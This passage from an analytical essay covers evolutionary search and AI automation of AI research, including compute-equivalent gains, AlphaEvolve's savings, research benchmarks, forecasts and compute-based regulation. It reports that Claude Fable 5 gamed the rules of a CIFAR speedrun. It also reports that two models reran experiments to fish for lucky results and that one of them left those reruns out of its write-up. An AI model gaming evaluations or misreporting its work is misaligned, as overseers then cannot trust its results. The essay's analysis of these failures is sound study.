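The last row is independent sampling at very large scale. A model with 300 million parameters that generated a million programs beat a model with 9 billion parameters that generated a thousand, even though the larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train. The estimates are rough, the models are now very old, and researchers may have published the benchmarks that most favored their techniques. The estimates still show that compute used to run a model can replace a lot of training compute across a whole class of problems.

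### Why a record doesn't convert

The calculation depends on how quickly unaided models improve with more training. In one of Davidson and colleagues' examples, 200 times as much compute raised a mathematics score by 20 points, and the technique raised it by 8. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the technique is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8. If the extra compute had raised the score by only 1 point, the same 8-point improvement would be equivalent to multiplying compute by 200⁸, which is more than a billion billion. The estimate would be larger because the benchmark responds so little to training, even though the technique is no better.

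Nobody has such a curve for packing 26 circles. It would probably be nearly flat near the record, because a model that can't run code is unlikely to write down 26 centres and radii accurate to six decimal places, however long it is trained. Davidson and colleagues say the measure stops being meaningful in cases like this. Even a reliable figure would apply only to circle packing, whereas more training usually improves a model at many tasks.

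An evolved agent's gain is easier to convert into an equivalent increase in training compute, since the agent works on many tasks. On ALE-Bench, AIDE85 running Gemini 3 Flash beat the starting agent running Claude Fable 5. If both companies published their models' training compute, the ratio would give an estimate of AIDE85's gain, but only a very rough one, because models from different companies differ in much more than compute.

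A better estimate would need a curve fitted to many models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits such curves, from pretraining compute to the score a model can reach after further training, and finds that they change little over time on most tasks. In mathematical reasoning, however, the score reachable with a given amount of compute keeps rising, so a gain calculated from last year's curve would be too large.

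### One percent of Gemini's training time

A saving in training compute can be expressed directly as a compute-equivalent gain. AlphaEvolve's kernel rule cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, so its gain is 1/0.99, or about 1.01.

A 1 percent saving in training compute is small compared with any plausible rate of improvement in training methods. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halved every year, the saving would equal about five days of that progress. If it fell tenfold a year, the saving would equal less than two days. It would take 69 successive savings of 1 percent to halve the compute.

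A search that cuts the cost of training by 1 percent can still be an excellent use of money. On a training run that costs $100 million (an invented figure), it saves $1 million, far more than most of the searches described so far cost. A lab has good reason to run every search that pays for itself, even if all of them together add little to the pace of progress.

### The case for a large role

The strongest reason to expect a larger contribution is that the gains can feed back into the work that produced them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the general loop in its *Technical primer* (2026), in which AI systems can take on more of the research as they improve, and that research leads to better systems. Evolutionary search could contribute at several points in this loop. If it made chips, kernels and training procedures each 5 percent more efficient, and the three gains multiplied,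 the total gain would be about 16 percent. The next search would then run on more efficient hardware with a better model.

Google's results reach well beyond one kernel. Besides the chip circuits and cache rules, Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve made Spanner, Google's large database system, write 20 percent less extra data to storage. It also suggested compiler changes that shrank software's storage footprint by nearly 9 percent. Both results support the claim that search can keep finding savings in systems skilled engineers have already worked on, though neither figure measures progress in AI.

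Better models also get more out of each hour of work on a scored problem. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment by METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities. METR gave people eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result. People directed the work, so this wasn't evolutionary search, but a script with a measured running time is the kind of program that evolutionary search can improve.

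Much of AI engineering has a score of this sort, such as running time, memory use or prediction error, but how much is an open question. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides a leading lab's research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates how far current AI automates each. A similar list of which tasks have a reliable automatic score would be more useful for judging the limits of evolutionary search.

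### The case for a small role

Good evaluators are scarce. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies checking AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science. Evolutionary search makes this worse in one respect, because it needs a check that can withstand thousands of programs, some of which will exploit any flaw in it. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports an example from AI research, in which Claude Fable 5 had to train an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy as quickly as possible on one graphics processor. The model set a record and also gamed the rules.

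When the score depends on training a model, testing a candidate also costs more than writing it. OpenRSI, an open research community, is turning real model-development projects into tests for AI agents. A run of each of its three sample tasks takes between 5,815 and 20,864 hours on H100 graphics processors, or about $17,000 to $63,000 at $3 an hour. Forty runs, the number that Oved and colleagues used for each procedure and task, would cost between $0.7 million and $2.5 million. Peng and colleagues found that testing on small parts of the data reduces the cost. However, a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

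How much the method adds also depends on which gains are left. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares optimisations by how deep the underlying idea is. Its example of a deep one is Muon, an optimiser that people developed in 2024 while competing to train a small language model quickly. Muon cut the training time by 21 percent. The essay also discusses TTT-Discover's record GPU routine for AlphaFold. The organisers of the competition for that routine called it similar to the best human solutions "but executed better". Such execution is valuable, but a lab can improve a routine only so far before it needs a different one.

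This argument is weaker than it would have been a year ago, because searches have found some new ideas, such as the gadgets for MAX-*k*-CUT. Evidence about AI research in general also counts against it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns when it studied progress at Anthropic. That study covered every way the company uses AI, so it can't show whether evolutionary search in particular is running out of easy gains.

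Finally, people usually choose the problem and decide what counts as better. AISI still describes people as setting research priorities and judging which results to pursue. The labs say people's share of this work is shrinking. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol worked from a fairly underspecified prompt, and that Anthropic says people make a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. That small share could still include the most important choices. But if models can choose worthwhile problems and write sound evaluators for them, this limit on evolutionary search will largely disappear.

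### Rediscovering a training method

InnovationEval is the most direct test of whether AI can invent a better way to train AI. Owen and Bye (2026) describe it in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* for the research group Epoch AI. They asked two models to develop a new training method and compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

That invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning on code or mathematics gives the model one number per attempt. With the newer method, the model also learns from text that explains a failure, such as an error message, and doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher.

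Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15 percent. Sol also seems to have reached this result by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol omitted its reruns from its write-up. A search with a noisy evaluator also selects results that scored well by chance, though unintentionally, so results from an agent that runs its own experiments need independent retesting as much as results from a search do.

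Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, fell short of the human paper's result even though they had probably been trained on the paper, so the missing idea wasn't the only obstacle. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the paper's method but stopped after several failed experiments.

InnovationEval didn't test evolutionary search, because its agents planned their own experiments, with no archive or rule for choosing parents. It is still relevant because its task had a score, and the agents fell short despite having a measurable goal and thousands of dollars of compute. A search that generated many more candidates would have had to train a model for each one. The test covers only one human invention, though, and Owen and Bye expect recent models to do far better than those of a year ago.

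### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on research without a score to optimize. It gave them the central question from each of two unpublished conference papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

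Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard on work that competes with their own. Still, the division between engineering and research fits other evidence. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the project, accepts that agents now make progress when success is easy to verify. This experiment didn't use evolutionary search either, and probably couldn't have. Without a score or a model that can judge the candidates, the search has no basis for preferring one to another.

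### Where agents beat the researchers

Agents did much better on a problem where scores were plentiful. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests, in small open models. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The score multiplied the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero.

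This is the only one of these studies that comes close to evolutionary search. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure. They posted every result with its code to a shared forum, ranked the methods on a leaderboard, and could extend one another's programs. The forum served as an archive, but each agent chose what to build on. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a test on flattery, the agents achieved 17.1 percent of the possible improvement, down from 23.3 percent. Each version was run only once, so this only weakly suggests that sharing helps.

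For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour per agent, five agents cost roughly $130 in model calls over that time, while a single idea from a researcher paid $150 an hour could cost up to $1,200.

However, the researchers had only one try and couldn't revise their idea after seeing a result, while the agents' winning score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest between people and AI. The experiment mainly shows the value of repeated attempts that use few resources and have a good evaluator, which is the best argument for evolutionary search.

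The winning methods also reduced the bad behaviour on a benchmark the agents never saw and in models up to 4.7 times as large, so their success wasn't merely luck. Giving agents a researcher's idea to start from didn't improve their results. As scores rose, the variety of ideas stayed flat or declined slightly. Of the methods for reducing flattery, 98 percent used the same basic approach.

Chen and colleagues also tried a larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. So this kind of search can help improve a leading lab's own model, provided someone has already worked out how to measure its failures.

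### Models as judges of research

When no program can score an idea, a search could use a language model to judge it. Chen and colleagues tried a limited version of this on two of the failures, flattery and power seeking, by letting agents accept a method only if a model rated it novel enough. The winning methods became more novel and scored at least as well on the benchmarks as those from ordinary runs. On the automated audit, the novel method did much better for power seeking but worse for flattery. The model judged only novelty, and the benchmarks still decided which method won, so this is weak evidence of how well a model's judgment could replace a missing score.

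An unreliable judge would slow a search down. Suppose a model has to pick the better of two ideas at each step, and a wrong choice sets the search back as far as a right one advances it. If the model is right 60 percent of the time, the search takes 60 steps forward and 40 back in every 100, for a net gain of 20. The net gain would be 60 if the model were right 80 percent of the time, and 100 if it were always right.

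A poor judge could also lead people to trust bad work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI system tries to cheat. Selection would add to this danger because it favours whatever looks convincing to the judge.

### Two positions from November 2026

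Forecasters disagree about how far AI will speed up its own development. On November 10, the AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecast much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the one who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

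Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold. Outsiders can't check much of METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

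If the forecast is right, evolutionary search will probably become one of many tools that automated researchers use. These researchers could write evaluators for problems that nobody has had time to measure, which would remove the method's biggest limitation. But the fixed search procedure might matter less, because capable agents can decide what to revise and when to start again. The 1.7-fold estimate includes all the ordinary coding, debugging and analysis that AI does at the company, so it doesn't measure this method's contribution.

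On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, but expect its effects on society to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by what AI can do. On this view, evolutionary search will matter most where an organisation can test a result and adopt it quickly, as Google did with its scheduling rule. Drugs designed with a better program would still have to wait for laboratory tests, trials and regulators.

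Lifland and colleagues forecast progress inside AI companies, while Kapoor and colleagues focus mainly on what happens outside them, so both could be right for a time. They disagree more about whether success at measurable tasks will soon extend to open-ended ones. The results from Chen and colleagues fit either view, because they show fast progress on failures that people had already learned to measure. An agent that finds an important unmeasured problem and builds a sound test for it would be the strongest evidence for the faster forecast.

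### Rules based on training compute

Some proposals for governing AI apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Regulators can hope to find large training runs because they need many specialised chips. Davidson and colleagues point out that such rules miss improvements made after training, which are often cheap enough for many more people to attempt.

Evolutionary search with a frozen model is an extreme case, because it involves no training. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run cost about $22,000, or about 0.04% of the $50 million that Davidson and colleagues cite as the compute cost of training GPT-4. The agent it produced also worked better than the one it started with when both used a model that wasn't part of the search. A regulator who had assessed that model on release would have seen only what it could do with the original agent.

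A rule based on training compute still covers the model used in the search, and a stronger model usually makes the search stronger. But the rule doesn't account for the capability that the search adds. It also becomes less effective as searches reduce the compute needed for training, because developers can then reach the same capability while staying under the limit. The 1 percent saving in training Gemini suggests that this effect is small so far.

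The capability that search adds to a model matters most for dangerous tasks that a computer can score. For example, a computer can easily test whether an attack on software succeeds, so a search could refine the attack without an expert judging each version. Harmful tasks that require slow laboratory work have no automatic evaluator, which gives some protection.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers test models for dangerous abilities with the best enhancements available, and treat the results as a lower limit. For tasks with an automatic score, this would mean running a well-funded search as part of the test. They also suggest a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model reaches a concerning level. The size of this buffer is hard to set because nobody can know in advance how much a later search will find.

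Companies that offer models through an online service can also monitor how customers use them, and might notice thousands of edits to one harmful program. Nobody can monitor an open model this way once people run it on their own machines, so the tests before its release have to allow for searches that anyone might run later, using models and search methods that don't exist yet.
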